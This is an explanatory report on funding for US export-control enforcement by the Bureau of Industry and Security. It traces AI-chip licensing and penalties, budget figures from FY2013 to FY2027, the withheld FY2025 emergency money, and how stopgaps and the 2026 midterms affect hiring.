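# Funding US export-control enforcement and the competition for national-security AI budgets

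## What is export-control enforcement, and how does Washington pay for it?

Export controls are legal limits on what people may send abroad, and to whom. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, runs US controls on dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, such as radars and advanced semiconductors. The State Department runs a separate system for weapons. Enforcement means checking that foreign buyers are who they claim to be, finding out when goods have gone where they should not have, and punishing the people responsible.

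The chips that train and run large AI models are dual-use items, so this bureau is responsible for keeping them from Chinese military users. The bureau is small, with $235.0 million from Congress for fiscal year (FY) 2026 (October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

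### One shipment of AI servers

Suppose an American manufacturer agrees to sell $100 million worth of AI servers to a data-center company in Malaysia. The route resembles one in a real case. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to a House committee as head of BIS, Kessler (2026) cited an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia.

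The seller starts by classifying the goods. Commerce's control list assigns a number to each kind of item, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the two most relevant here: 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers built around them. Basic commercial goods generally need no permission unless the buyer, use or destination is restricted.

Whether AI servers need a license (BIS's permission for an export) depends on where they are going and who is buying them. Advanced AI hardware bound for Malaysia has needed one since November 19, 2026, when a new rule on remote access to chips took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the earlier controls as narrower,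 generally covering chips going directly to China or Macau, or to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. Before the new rule, a Malaysian company with no parent in China or Macau could therefore generally have bought the same servers without a license.

The seller must also check whether the buyer is on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that the government reasonably believes are acting against US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of doing so. Exports to a listed party need a license, which BIS often refuses. A clean search proves little by itself. The evasion cases in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) involved front companies, false end-user statements and ownership structures that hid the final recipient. The seller therefore has to ask questions as well. According to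 National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), under the November rule a data center that cannot or will not supply enough information about its own customers raises a red flag, which the exporter must resolve before going ahead.

If the order needs a license, the seller applies to BIS. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, gives the fullest public description of what happens next. Licensing officers study the application, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may each make a recommendation. BIS then approves the application, denies it or returns it without action, for example when information is missing. An approval can include conditions on how the buyer uses the servers.

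BIS may also order an end-use check. Before the licensing decision, an official can verify that the Malaysian company is reliable and the purchase legitimate. After delivery, an official can confirm that the servers are in the right place and being used as declared. Export control officers, who are BIS enforcement officials stationed abroad, do much of this work. In 2023, BIS counted 1,509 end-use checks of both kinds and processed 37,943 license applications. With so few checks, some of them on goods that needed no license, most licensed exports went out on written assurances.

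Suppose the servers then leave Malaysia for a buyer in China. Special agents at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), who have law-enforcement powers, investigate, and the case can lead to criminal charges, civil penalties, or both. Federal prosecutors bring the criminal charges. Under the U.S. Code, they must show that the person acted willfully, and the maximum penalty is a $1 million fine per violation and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. BIS imposes civil penalties itself, and the civil provision doesn't require willfulness. The BIS *Penalties* page listed the civil maximum, as of January 15, 2025, as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

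For AI hardware, the limit of twice the transaction value matters more, because the fixed amount sets the ceiling only for deals worth less than about $187,000. If BIS treated the whole $100 million order as one violation, the ceiling would be $200 million, far more than a criminal fine of $1 million. Penalties can reach the ceiling. In February 2026, Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking tools, agreed to pay about $252 million, which was exactly the statutory maximum of twice the transaction value, according to Miller & Chevalier.

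BIS can also bar a company from some or all US exports. A temporary denial order does this for up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. After certain criminal convictions, the bar can last ten years. Other businesses break the law if they take part in an export transaction with a denied party, so a denial order may hurt a firm that depends on American chips more than a fine would.

### The bureau's parts and its legal basis

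Two of BIS's units did most of the work in that example. Export Administration writes the rules and decides license applications. Export Enforcement investigates, runs end-use checks and builds penalty cases. In FY2024, GAO found, Enforcement had 247 funded positions and Administration 218, out of 585 in the whole bureau. (A position is a funded job, whether or not anyone holds it. At the end of that year 52 of the 585 were vacant.)

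Nearly all the rest belong to a newer office, the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS). It screens American supply chains for technology from foreign adversaries, so it deals with what comes into the country rather than with exports. Kessler told the committee that its main current task is a rule that keeps such technology out of cars sold in the United States. OICTS is budgeted under Management and Policy Coordination, the component that also pays for the bureau's leadership. Export Administration also investigates whether imports threaten national security, which can lead to tariffs. A rise in the bureau's total budget may therefore add nothing to the policing of chip exports.

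The legal basis for export-control enforcement is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, though much of the system is older. Commerce built its regulations under a 1979 act, and when that act lapsed, the government used emergency economic powers to keep them in force. The 2018 Act gave the regulations a permanent legal basis and added duties, including identifying and controlling "emerging and foundational" technologies. It also strengthened enforcement by expanding investigative authority, authorizing border searches and undercover operations, and setting the penalties described above.

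### The chip rules, October 2022 to May 2025

BIS built the controls on AI chips in stages.

- In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips above set performance thresholds, and of the tools for making advanced chips.
- In October 2023 it rewrote the thresholds, because Nvidia had designed chips for the Chinese market that fell just below the old ones. It also extended license requirements to dozens of other countries, to make rerouting harder.
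- In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, along with more chipmaking tools, and put 140 more parties on the Entity List.
- In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the whole world into three tiers. Close allies would be exempt from licensing, a middle group could expect approval, and China and similar destinations could expect refusal. A companion rule made chip manufacturers look harder at their customers.
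- On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind it.

The announcement did not repeal the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it and promised a formal notice later. The regulation stayed on the books until that notice came eighteen months afterwards, as part of the November 2026 rule. The order not to enforce it was not due to a budget shortage. The older China controls and the companion rule for manufacturers stayed in force throughout.

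### From a request to money BIS can spend

The 2018 Act gives BIS its powers, but Congress has to pass separate laws every year to fund it. FY2027 began on October 1, 2026, and Congress had not finished that year's funding laws by early December.

Funding begins with the President's budget request. For FY2027, the administration requested $450.0 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) while proposing to cut the Commerce Department's overall budget by 12.4 percent. The request has no legal force, and it does not reliably show how much BIS needs. BIS officials told GAO that they often substantially cut their staffing requests because of statutory limits on spending.

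In Congress, the appropriations committee in each chamber then divides its total among twelve subcommittees, each of which writes one annual spending bill. Each share, called a subcommittee allocation or "302(b)" allocation after the relevant section of the budget law, is a ceiling on that bill's spending. BIS gets its money from the bill for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies (the CJS bill), which also funds the FBI and NASA. Once the ceiling is set, any extra money for BIS has to come from something else in that bill. The Pentagon gets its money from a different bill with its own ceiling.

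Each chamber drafts its own version of each appropriations bill. A subcommittee writes a text, the full committee amends and approves it at a markup, and the chamber votes. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of its CJS text, listed $414.2 million for BIS out of $81.1 billion, or about 0.5 percent. The Senate had not voted on that figure. The text, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is marked as a draft "in preparation for markup". On November 24 *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), an update from the law firm Akin, reported that the House had passed three of the twelve bills and the Senate none.

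An enacted level, the amount the agency may legally spend, exists only once both chambers pass identical text and the President signs it. This tends to happen late. The FY2026 CJS bill, for example, became law on January 23, 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year it funded.

A continuing resolution is a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, usually at the previous year's level, until the full-year bills pass. According to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, the President signed the current one on September 2, and it expires on December 11, 2026. BIS can therefore spend at roughly the FY2026 rate. A simple daily share of $235.0 million comes to about $46 million for the 72 days from October 1 through December 11. The budget request would take Export Enforcement from 299 positions to 669, but a stopgap at last year's level does not fund the other 370.

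Congress can write exceptions, known as anomalies, into a stopgap for programs that cannot run on last year's terms. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that by December 3 the White House had sent over a list of anomalies for a further resolution lasting until March 31. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) quotes a Republican member of the Senate Appropriations Committee who expected a stopgap into February or March. In FY2025, Congress never passed a full-year appropriations bill, and BIS spent the whole year on a continuing resolution at the FY2024 level. If a stopgap runs out with nothing to replace it, agencies face a shutdown. Miller & Chevalier list a long shutdown as one of the reasons BIS processed licenses more slowly in 2025 and early 2026.

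Congress can also provide money outside this cycle. In 2022 it passed an emergency supplemental for Ukraine that included about $22 million for BIS, which the bureau could not use to add permanent positions. Congress can also use reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority. Republicans approved roughly $150 billion in extra defense money this way in the FY2026 cycle, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

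The growth rate for BIS depends on which figures are compared, so a single rate can mean very little. The FY2027 request is 91.5 percent above the FY2026 enacted level, while the Senate draft is 76 percent above it. The FY2027 request is 49 percent above the FY2026 request, which was $303 million in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Growth in what BIS could actually spend in the first week of December 2026 was about zero.

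Congress enacted $235.0 million, about 78 percent of the $303 million that BIS requested in its FY2026 submission. One exhibit in the submission gives $239.2 million, but it covers only the part of the request that BIS classes as defense-related. Comparing that figure with the enacted amount would wrongly suggest that BIS got nearly everything it asked for.

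## How much money has the Bureau of Industry and Security received?

Congress gave BIS about $94 million for FY2013 and $235.0 million for FY2026, an increase to about two and a half times the earlier amount, without adjusting for inflation. Much of the growth came in FY2022 and FY2023, after which the budget stayed flat for two years and then jumped again. The FY2027 request would add $215 million in a single year, more than the total increase from FY2013 to FY2026.

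The table's amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the year-to-year changes GAO reports, and a dash means the figure is missing.

| Fiscal year | Request | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | — | — | — | about 94 |
| 2014–2020 | — | — | — | — |
| 2021 | — | — | — | about 133 |
| 2022 | — | — | — | 141, plus 22.1 in the Ukraine supplemental |
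| 2023 | — | — | — | about 191 |
| 2024 | — | — | — | 191 |
| 2025 | — | — | — | 191, of which the White House withheld 20 |
| 2026 | 303 | 303 | 211 | 235 |
| 2027 | 450 | 450 (committee bill) | 414.2 (draft text) | none as of December 3, 2026; stopgap at the 2026 rate |

### FY2013 to FY2024

According to GAO, BIS's appropriation grew by about $97 million (104 percent) from FY2013 to FY2024, or about $66 million (52 percent) after adjusting for inflation. GAO also reports average inflation-adjusted growth of about 4.8 percent a year. That looks like an average of the yearly changes, because a steady rate of about 3.9 percent a year would produce the 52 percent total.

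GAO measures growth from BIS's FY2013 funding after Congress rescinded (took back) $8.2 million of it, which makes the growth slightly larger. Without the rescission, the starting point would be about $102 million and the growth about 88 percent.

About $58 million of the $97 million came in FY2022 and FY2023. The other $39 million or so came over the eight years from FY2014 to FY2021, an average of less than $5 million a year.

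GAO includes the 2022 Ukraine supplemental in the $58 million, but increases in the regular appropriation add up to that amount without it. The regular appropriation rose by about $8 million in FY2022 and by $50 million in FY2023. The supplemental was one-time money, available until September 30, 2024, so it had dropped out of the yearly appropriation well before the end of GAO's period.

The supplemental helped BIS hire before its regular budget grew. BIS used part of the money to create 57 temporary positions, and over the next two years it moved 56 of them into vacant permanent jobs, 26 in Export Enforcement and 30 in Export Administration. It paid for those jobs from its regular FY2023 and FY2024 budgets.

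That larger budget also had a new office to pay for. BIS spent $26 million of the FY2023 increase on OICTS, the office that screens technology coming into US supply chains. The other $24 million was barely more than the $22.1 million supplemental, which Congress did not repeat. On these figures the money provided for everything except OICTS went from about $163 million in FY2022 to about $165 million in FY2023, which is close to flat. (The comparison is rough. Appropriators expected BIS to start the supply-chain work out of its FY2022 money, and BIS could spread the supplemental over more than one year.)

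Staffing followed the same pattern. Funded positions rose from 403 in FY2013 to 585 in FY2024. Of the 182 new positions, 104 went to OICTS, 76 to Export Enforcement, and one to Export Administration.

BIS's enacted appropriation stayed at its FY2023 level of about $191 million in FY2024 and FY2025, even as the agency expanded its controls considerably with the chip rules of October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025.

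### FY2025: the $20 million that the White House withheld

The full-year continuing resolution that Congress passed in March 2025 kept BIS at $191 million. Of that, $20 million was designated as emergency funding, which is exempt from the statutory spending caps. Congress makes this designation in the law, and the President then has to make it too.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, accepted only part of the law's emergency money. Its memo of March 24, 2025 left out BIS's $20 million, about 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* collects the objections from both parties over the next ten days.

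The legal question was whether the President could accept some of the emergency items and reject others. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, argued that the law gave the administration an "all-or-nothing" choice over the emergency money. Nearly every appropriations act under statutory caps for more than twenty years had contained the same provision, she wrote, and OMB's director, Russ Vought, had himself treated it as all-or-nothing during the first Trump term.

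Susan Collins and Patty Murray, the Republican chair and Democratic vice chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, also pointed out that two earlier stopgaps for FY2025 had contained the same emergency money and that the administration had never asked Congress to remove it. Six Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee called the withholding illegal and asked Vought for his legal justification.

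Under DeLauro's reading, the President could not refuse only particular items, but he could still have refused the whole package. BIS would then have lawfully lost its $20 million, and every other agency with emergency money in the law would have lost that money too. The reading still gives BIS real protection in practice, because refusing everything would have meant giving up money the administration wanted. Twenty years of consistent practice is decent evidence of what both branches thought the provision meant, but it is not a court ruling, and the exchange does not include OMB's legal argument.

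In mid-July 2025 the trade press was still treating the $20 million as cut. It is unclear whether OMB released any of it before the fiscal year ended, or whether a court ever considered the dispute.

Funding for the International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, may show how the White House and Congress handled the emergency money afterwards. The agency, which promotes American exports, had $50 million of emergency money in the same law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade-Related Agencies* (2025) reports that the White House's budget tables of late May 2025 put the agency's FY2025 funding exactly $50 million below what Congress had appropriated. The report, written in November, still counted the full amount. So for that agency at least, the White House and Congress were using different figures for the same year.

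### Two baselines, two increases

Congress enacted $191 million for BIS in FY2025, but OMB left it with $171 million. Any statement about the FY2026 "increase" depends on which figure is the baseline.

Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* gave both versions for the House bill. The other percentages in this table are calculated the same way.

| FY2026 figure | Against $191 million | Against $171 million |
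|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, $211 million | +$20 million (10.5%) | +$40 million (23%) |
| Enacted, $235 million | +$44 million (23%) | +$64 million (37%) |
| Request and House bill, $303 million | +$112 million (59%) | +$132 million (77%) |

Either the Senate bill or the final law can be described as a 23 percent increase, depending on the baseline. Measured from the lower baseline, half of the Senate's increase would only have restored money that OMB had withheld.

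Congressional appropriators use $191 million as the baseline, which is the right number for judging what Congress decided. $171 million is probably better for judging how much more BIS could do in FY2026 than in the year before, provided that OMB never released the difference. Comparing FY2026 with FY2023 avoids the problem. BIS's funding grew from $191 million in FY2023 to $235 million in FY2026, or about 7 percent a year before inflation, well below the 37 percent one-year increase measured from $171 million.

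The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) compared its FY2026 figures with FY2024 in the defense-related spending exhibit of its FY2026 budget request, which has no column for FY2025, the disputed year.

### FY2026: $303 million requested, $235 million enacted

The administration asked for $303 million in May 2025. Kessler told a House subcommittee in June that most of the increase would pay for hundreds of new compliance and enforcement staff. The exhibit on defense-related spending is consistent with his statement, showing a rise of $121.8 million over FY2024, of which $103.4 million was for Export Enforcement.

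House appropriators put the full $303 million into the bill they released on July 14, 2025. Three days later, the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 19 to 10 to approve a bill with $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*. The $92 million gap was nearly half of BIS's existing budget.

Congress had not settled the FY2026 budget for BIS by October 1, 2025. Funding lapsed, and a stopgap then kept agencies running at FY2025 levels until January 30, 2026. Negotiators from the two chambers released a compromise on January 5. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the White House supported it, the House passed it with two other spending bills by 397 votes to 28, and the Senate followed by 82 to 15. BIS received $235 million, which was below the $257 million midpoint between the chambers' proposals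 and much closer to the Senate's figure.

The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, a summary of the final law, describes BIS's funding as a response to growing threats from illegal exports of dual-use technology, and lists the $44 million increase among its measures against foreign adversaries. This explains the increase, but not why BIS got $68 million less than the President had requested and the House had proposed.

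One likely reason is that the bill had almost no room to grow. The Congressional Research Service puts the total for the CJS agencies at $185 million above FY2025, or 0.2 percent, and BIS's $44 million was almost a quarter of that. The Senate committee's bill also funded things the President wanted to cut, giving the International Trade Administration $173 million more than he requested.

Senators also had a reason to doubt the $303 million figure, though there is no sign that this decided the matter. Three weeks before the Senate committee voted, GAO reported that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had not documented how it arrived at the staff numbers in its yearly requests. The last bureau-wide planning effort, in 2016, was supposed to guide budgets from FY2018 to FY2022, but GAO found no mention of it in the requests for those years. GAO reviewed requests only up to FY2025, so it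 did not assess the FY2026 figure. Still, an appropriator would have had little evidence to explain why BIS needed $303 million rather than, say, $250 million.

### FY2027: $450 million requested, and nothing settled

The FY2027 request was much larger, at $450 million. Most of the $215 million increase is for enforcement, whose budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

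Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the request before House appropriators on April 23, 2026. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that he presented it as a way to enforce export controls and stop the diversion of semiconductors to China and other adversaries. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that had protested the withholding a year earlier, urged the leaders of both appropriations committees in an April 22 letter to provide the whole increase.

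House appropriators agreed to the full $450 million within days. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* (2026) lists that amount, although the bill's total would fall by $670 million. The committee's stated reason is to safeguard American technology and "fully support President Trump's export control strategy". The full committee approved the bill 32 to 28 on May 13, according to the appropriations tracker in fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The narrow margin is weak evidence of members' views on BIS funding, because BIS accounts for well under one percent of the bill.

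Six months later, on November 12, 2026, after the midterm elections, Collins released a draft Senate CJS text with $414.2 million for BIS, $35.8 million less than the request. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote in its summary that the money would protect advanced technologies from foreign adversaries. In its opening pages, the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists BIS among the trade agencies that receive "targeted investments" and describes in general terms the need to balance competing priorities with limited resources.

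The House and Senate are $35.8 million apart on FY2027, compared with $92 million on FY2026, when the Senate proposed barely two-thirds of the House figure. Even the lower FY2027 proposal would raise BIS's budget by 76 percent, and any figure between the two would be by far the largest increase in the series. The final figure could still fall outside that range, especially since a different Congress may write the deal.

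### What a stopgap does to hiring

Until there is a funding deal, BIS operates on FY2026 money. Rosenberg (2026) explains in *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* that a stopgap excludes money for new programs by default.

Under these terms, BIS can still fill vacancies in jobs that the FY2026 budget already covers, but it cannot add staff for a budget that Congress has not passed. A new special agent must be paid every year, and BIS would run out of money if it started hiring for a $414 million budget while receiving $235 million and the larger budget never came.

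A late increase is also hard to use well. Suppose the stopgap continues until March 31, 2027 and Congress then enacts the Senate's $414.2 million. BIS would have spent about $117 million by then and would have about $297 million left for the remaining six months, or about two and a half times as much as it spent in the first six. Recruiting, vetting and training agents takes time, so BIS could hardly spend all of that on staff by September 30, and its field offices would probably grow much less than its budget. It could spend some of the money on equipment and software, but it could keep the rest for the following year only if Congress's terms allowed it.

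Something similar happened on a smaller scale in FY2026. The increase became law on January 23, so BIS had a little over eight months to use it.

The full-year stopgap in FY2025 was harsher because it gave BIS no increase. BIS had asked for $3.5 million that year to begin modernizing its computer systems, and any money for the project now had to come from other spending. The project was partly meant to fix a problem GAO had found in licensing, where officials at other departments could not easily see everything BIS knew about a foreign buyer.

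Repeated stopgaps also discourage planning. BIS officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" was one reason they did not forecast their needs beyond the next yearly request. That is understandable, but a bureau without a multi-year plan is less ready to hire quickly when a large increase arrives.

Congress could avoid some of this by writing an exception for BIS into the next stopgap. It makes exceptions for civilian programs as well as military ones. The current stopgap extended a government fund for modernizing technology and the legal authority for sharing information about cyber threats, as Smith (2026) notes in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*. On November 23, the White House sent Congress a 12-page list of requested exceptions. Rosenberg counts 22 Pentagon programs on it, and the civilian items he mentions include $2 billion for NASA's return to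 the Moon and over $2 billion for fighting wildfires. Neither he nor Akin mentions BIS, but both describe only the larger or more contested requests, so the list could still include a small exception for BIS.

### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control on January 3, 2027. *The Topline* (2026), an appropriations newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, counted 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats for them by mid-November, with some races still open. Collins lost her seat, and DeLauro and Murray are expected to lead the two appropriations committees.

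This gives the $414.2 million less weight. Akin expects that the Senate committee will almost certainly never vote on the drafts Collins released, and that they will instead be used in negotiations. Jerry Moran, the Republican who chairs the Senate's CJS subcommittee, is staying in the Senate and says he is exploring a bid to become the committee's senior Republican. If he succeeds, Murray will be negotiating with a senator who knows BIS's budget well.

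There is no obvious reason to expect the new chairs to turn against BIS, since both objected when OMB withheld the $20 million. But they also want more money for domestic programs, and Murray has complained that the Senate drafts raise defense spending while leaving "crumbs for everyone else". A larger CJS ceiling would make it easier to give BIS what it asked for. If the ceiling does not change, BIS's increase would have to compete with Democratic efforts to restore money for other agencies in the bill.

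Even with their new majority, Democrats will need at least five Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever they pass.

The elections may matter more for whether BIS receives the money that Congress enacts. Akin expects Murray and DeLauro to insist on limits to "pocket rescissions", where a President asks to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress acts. DeLauro also wants to block a proposed White House budget rule that she thinks would give political appointees much more control over federal spending. Neither measure targets the method OMB used in 2025, which was to refuse an emergency designation. But both are part of the same dispute over how much discretion the White House has once an appropriation is law, and BIS has already lost a tenth of a year's budget in that dispute.

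The immediate issue is how long the next stopgap should last. Murray wants it to cover the whole government and run into early 2027, so that the new majority can write the final bills. DeLauro would prefer to pass the uncontroversial full-year bills now and cover the rest with a stopgap. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that she favors an end date in February. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House committee until January, wants to finish as many full-year bills as he can. The White House suggests an end date of March 31.

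The war with Iran complicates all of these plans. Some Democrats have said they will not vote for any stopgap that lets the administration keep funding the war. Senator Chris Van Hollen made that demand central to his campaign to lead the Senate Democrats. On December 1 he lost by 38 votes to 12 to Chuck Schumer, who had not endorsed it. His defeat probably makes a shutdown over the war somewhat less likely, but IBTimes UK reports that Senator Tim Kaine was still preparing a proposal to block money for offensive operations.

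The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported that no new stopgap was in place as of December 3 and that the odds of a shutdown by December 12 were 17.5 percent on the betting site Polymarket. If funding lapses, it will be the third lapse of 2026, according to Trapnell. If Congress passes an extension instead, its end date will determine how much of the fiscal year BIS has left to use any increase: about eight months if the final bill arrives at the end of January, and six if it arrives at the end of March.

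## What does the money buy, and does enforcement pay for itself?

How much any budget does for chip controls depends on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) divides it. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, which contains the $303 million request, breaks down the $191 million that Congress provided for FY2024. Export Enforcement got $86.0 million, Export Administration got $74.2 million, and Management and Policy Coordination got $30.9 million for 120 positions, all but 16 of them in OICTS.

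Enforcement got a little under half of the FY2024 budget. If OICTS still cost about $26 million, as it did in FY2023, it got about a seventh, and the bureau's leadership got roughly $5 million.

Enforcement has received most of the new money since then. Kessler put the enforcement budget for FY2026 at $122 million, which means it got about $36 million of the bureau's $44 million increase.

| | FY2024 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
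|---|---|---|---|
| Export Enforcement | $86M, 247 positions | $122M, 299 positions | $301M, 669 positions |
| Rest of the bureau | $105M, 338 positions | $113M, about 330 positions | $149M, 408 positions |
| Total | $191M, 585 positions | $235M, about 629 positions | $450M, 1,077 positions |
| Enforcement's share of the money | 45% | 52% | 67% |

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* gives the total of 1,077 positions. The figures marked "about" are that total minus the new jobs in the request, so they are right only if the known list of new jobs is complete.

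### Where the new jobs went, FY2013 to FY2024

OICTS accounted for 57 percent of the positions BIS added over these years. GAO found that Enforcement grew by 44 percent, from 171 positions to 247, while Export Administration went from 217 to 218.

BIS processed 24,782 license applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, an increase from about 114 to 174 per Export Administration position. Some of the unit's other work shrank over the decade, with requests to classify goods falling by a third and reviews of which department has jurisdiction over an item falling by 84 percent. But the unit also runs the tariff investigations, which have multiplied since 2025.

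End-use checks grew about as fast as Enforcement's staff between 2013 and 2023. They rose 46 percent, from 1,033 to 1,509, and the bureau did about six checks per enforcement position in both years.

Licensing has since slowed. The average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025, according to a July 2026 letter from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. A rise in applications doesn't seem to be the cause, because BIS processed only 30,500 in 2025, about 20 percent below the yearly average for 2019 to 2023. Warren wrote that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff. She asked how many people had left BIS since January 20, 2025, and whether staff losses explain the delay. She also cited reports that Kessler was holding up applications while he reviewed large numbers of documents, a problem that more staff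 would not solve.

Her question also matters for the budget figures, because they count vacant positions. At the end of FY2024, 19 of Enforcement's 247 positions were vacant, along with 14 in Export Administration and 18 in OICTS. Miller & Chevalier describe "significant personnel turnover" between the start of 2025 and the middle of 2026. Enforcement could therefore have well under 299 people working in its 299 positions.

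### What the FY2027 request would buy

Enforcement's 370 additional positions consist of 290 special agents, 57 analysts and 23 support specialists. The analysts would mainly find leads for the agents to investigate.

Export Administration would get $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, but they would mostly help with enforcement as well. To prosecute someone for an unlicensed export, the government has to show that the item needed a license, and engineers decide that and testify about it in court. In 2025 the unit had 33 technical staff doing this for about 150 criminal investigators. Nothing in the request seems aimed at ordinary license applications. Mondaq warns exporters that even the full $450 million may not get them faster license decisions.

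Another $20 million would go to import investigations that can lead to tariffs under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Mondaq gives the exact sum as $19.8 million, for 40 analysts. That is more than the $11.7 million for engineers, and it is not directly related to keeping chips out of China. OICTS would get no increase because Kessler expects its workload to stay steady.

These items add up to about $210 million of the $215 million increase. The remaining $5 million or so may cover pay raises and other rising costs.

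#### The 40 officials abroad

The request would also raise the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65. These 40 do not add to Enforcement's total increase of 370, which the agents, analysts and support staff already account for in full.

The dollar figures support the same conclusion. Roll Call reports nearly $152 million for the 290 agents and 23 support specialists, and Mondaq gives $151.9 million for the 290 agents and the expansion abroad. If both describe the same budget line, the 40 overseas officials are among those 313 people, and most or all of them are probably agents, since only 23 are support staff.

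Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, however, describes the 290 as domestic agents. That would be correct if BIS sent 40 of its existing staff abroad and replaced them at home. Either way, the number of agents working inside the United States would rise by about 250, not 290.

#### Cost per position

| Increase | Money | Positions | Cost per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement, FY2026 request | $106M | 226 | $469,000 |
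| Enforcement, FY2027 request | $179M | 370 | $484,000 |
| Engineers and technical experts, FY2027 request | $11.7M | 38 | $308,000 |
| Section 232 analysts, FY2027 request | $19.8M | 40 | $495,000 |

These figures cover more than salary. An agent also needs a vehicle, a weapon, training, travel money and somewhere to work, and a post abroad costs more than one at home. By comparison, Enforcement's FY2026 budget comes to about $408,000 for each of its 299 positions.

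A new position's first-year cost is a poor guide to its cost in later years. The FY2026 request assumed that BIS would hire gradually, so the 226 new enforcement positions would supply only 176 full-time years of work. In the second year, BIS would have to pay everyone for all twelve months but would not have to buy their equipment again.

Each tariff analyst position would cost slightly more than one in Enforcement and about 60 percent more than an engineer's, which is odd for desk work. Part of the $19.8 million probably pays for something other than the 40 analysts, such as contractors or data.

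#### $301 million or $255 million?

Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, gives about $255 million for export enforcement, $46 million less than Kessler's figure of $301 million. The most likely explanation is that Kessler gives the full enforcement budget and Torres gives only the part BIS classes as defense-related. In the FY2026 request, BIS classed $158.1 million of Enforcement's $192.0 million budget, or 82 percent, as defense-related. The same share of $301 million would be about $248 million, close to Torres's figure.

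This is a guess, because the match is not exact and the share varies (it was 64 percent in FY2024). The right figure for measuring growth is $301 million, because Kessler gives it on the same basis as the $122 million for FY2026.

### The missing workforce plan

BIS still has no long-term workforce plan that would show whether 370 is the right number of people. The workload figures it gave GAO are counts of tasks and don't measure how long each task takes or how many people it needs.

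In March 2024 Commerce officials produced what BIS called a workload assessment. BIS told GAO that the numbers were based on a staffing model, but when GAO asked for the underlying analysis, the material BIS sent did not include the model. The consulting firm Deloitte assessed OICTS's staffing needs in 2021, but that study did not cover Enforcement or licensing.

A GAO report recommended that BIS write a long-term workforce plan, and Commerce agreed. In December 2025, Commerce told GAO that it did not plan to respond further to the report's recommendations. In April 2026, BIS requested the largest budget increase in its history. GAO still lists the workforce plan recommendation as open.

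For FY2026, BIS said it needed 193 new agents to bring caseloads down to 6 to 10 per agent, the range it considers typical for similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. The arithmetic roughly works, since about 150 agents with 23 cases each have 3,450 cases, which would be about ten each for 343 agents. But this assumes that the number of cases stays the same, and BIS also wants to hire 57 analysts to find more cases.

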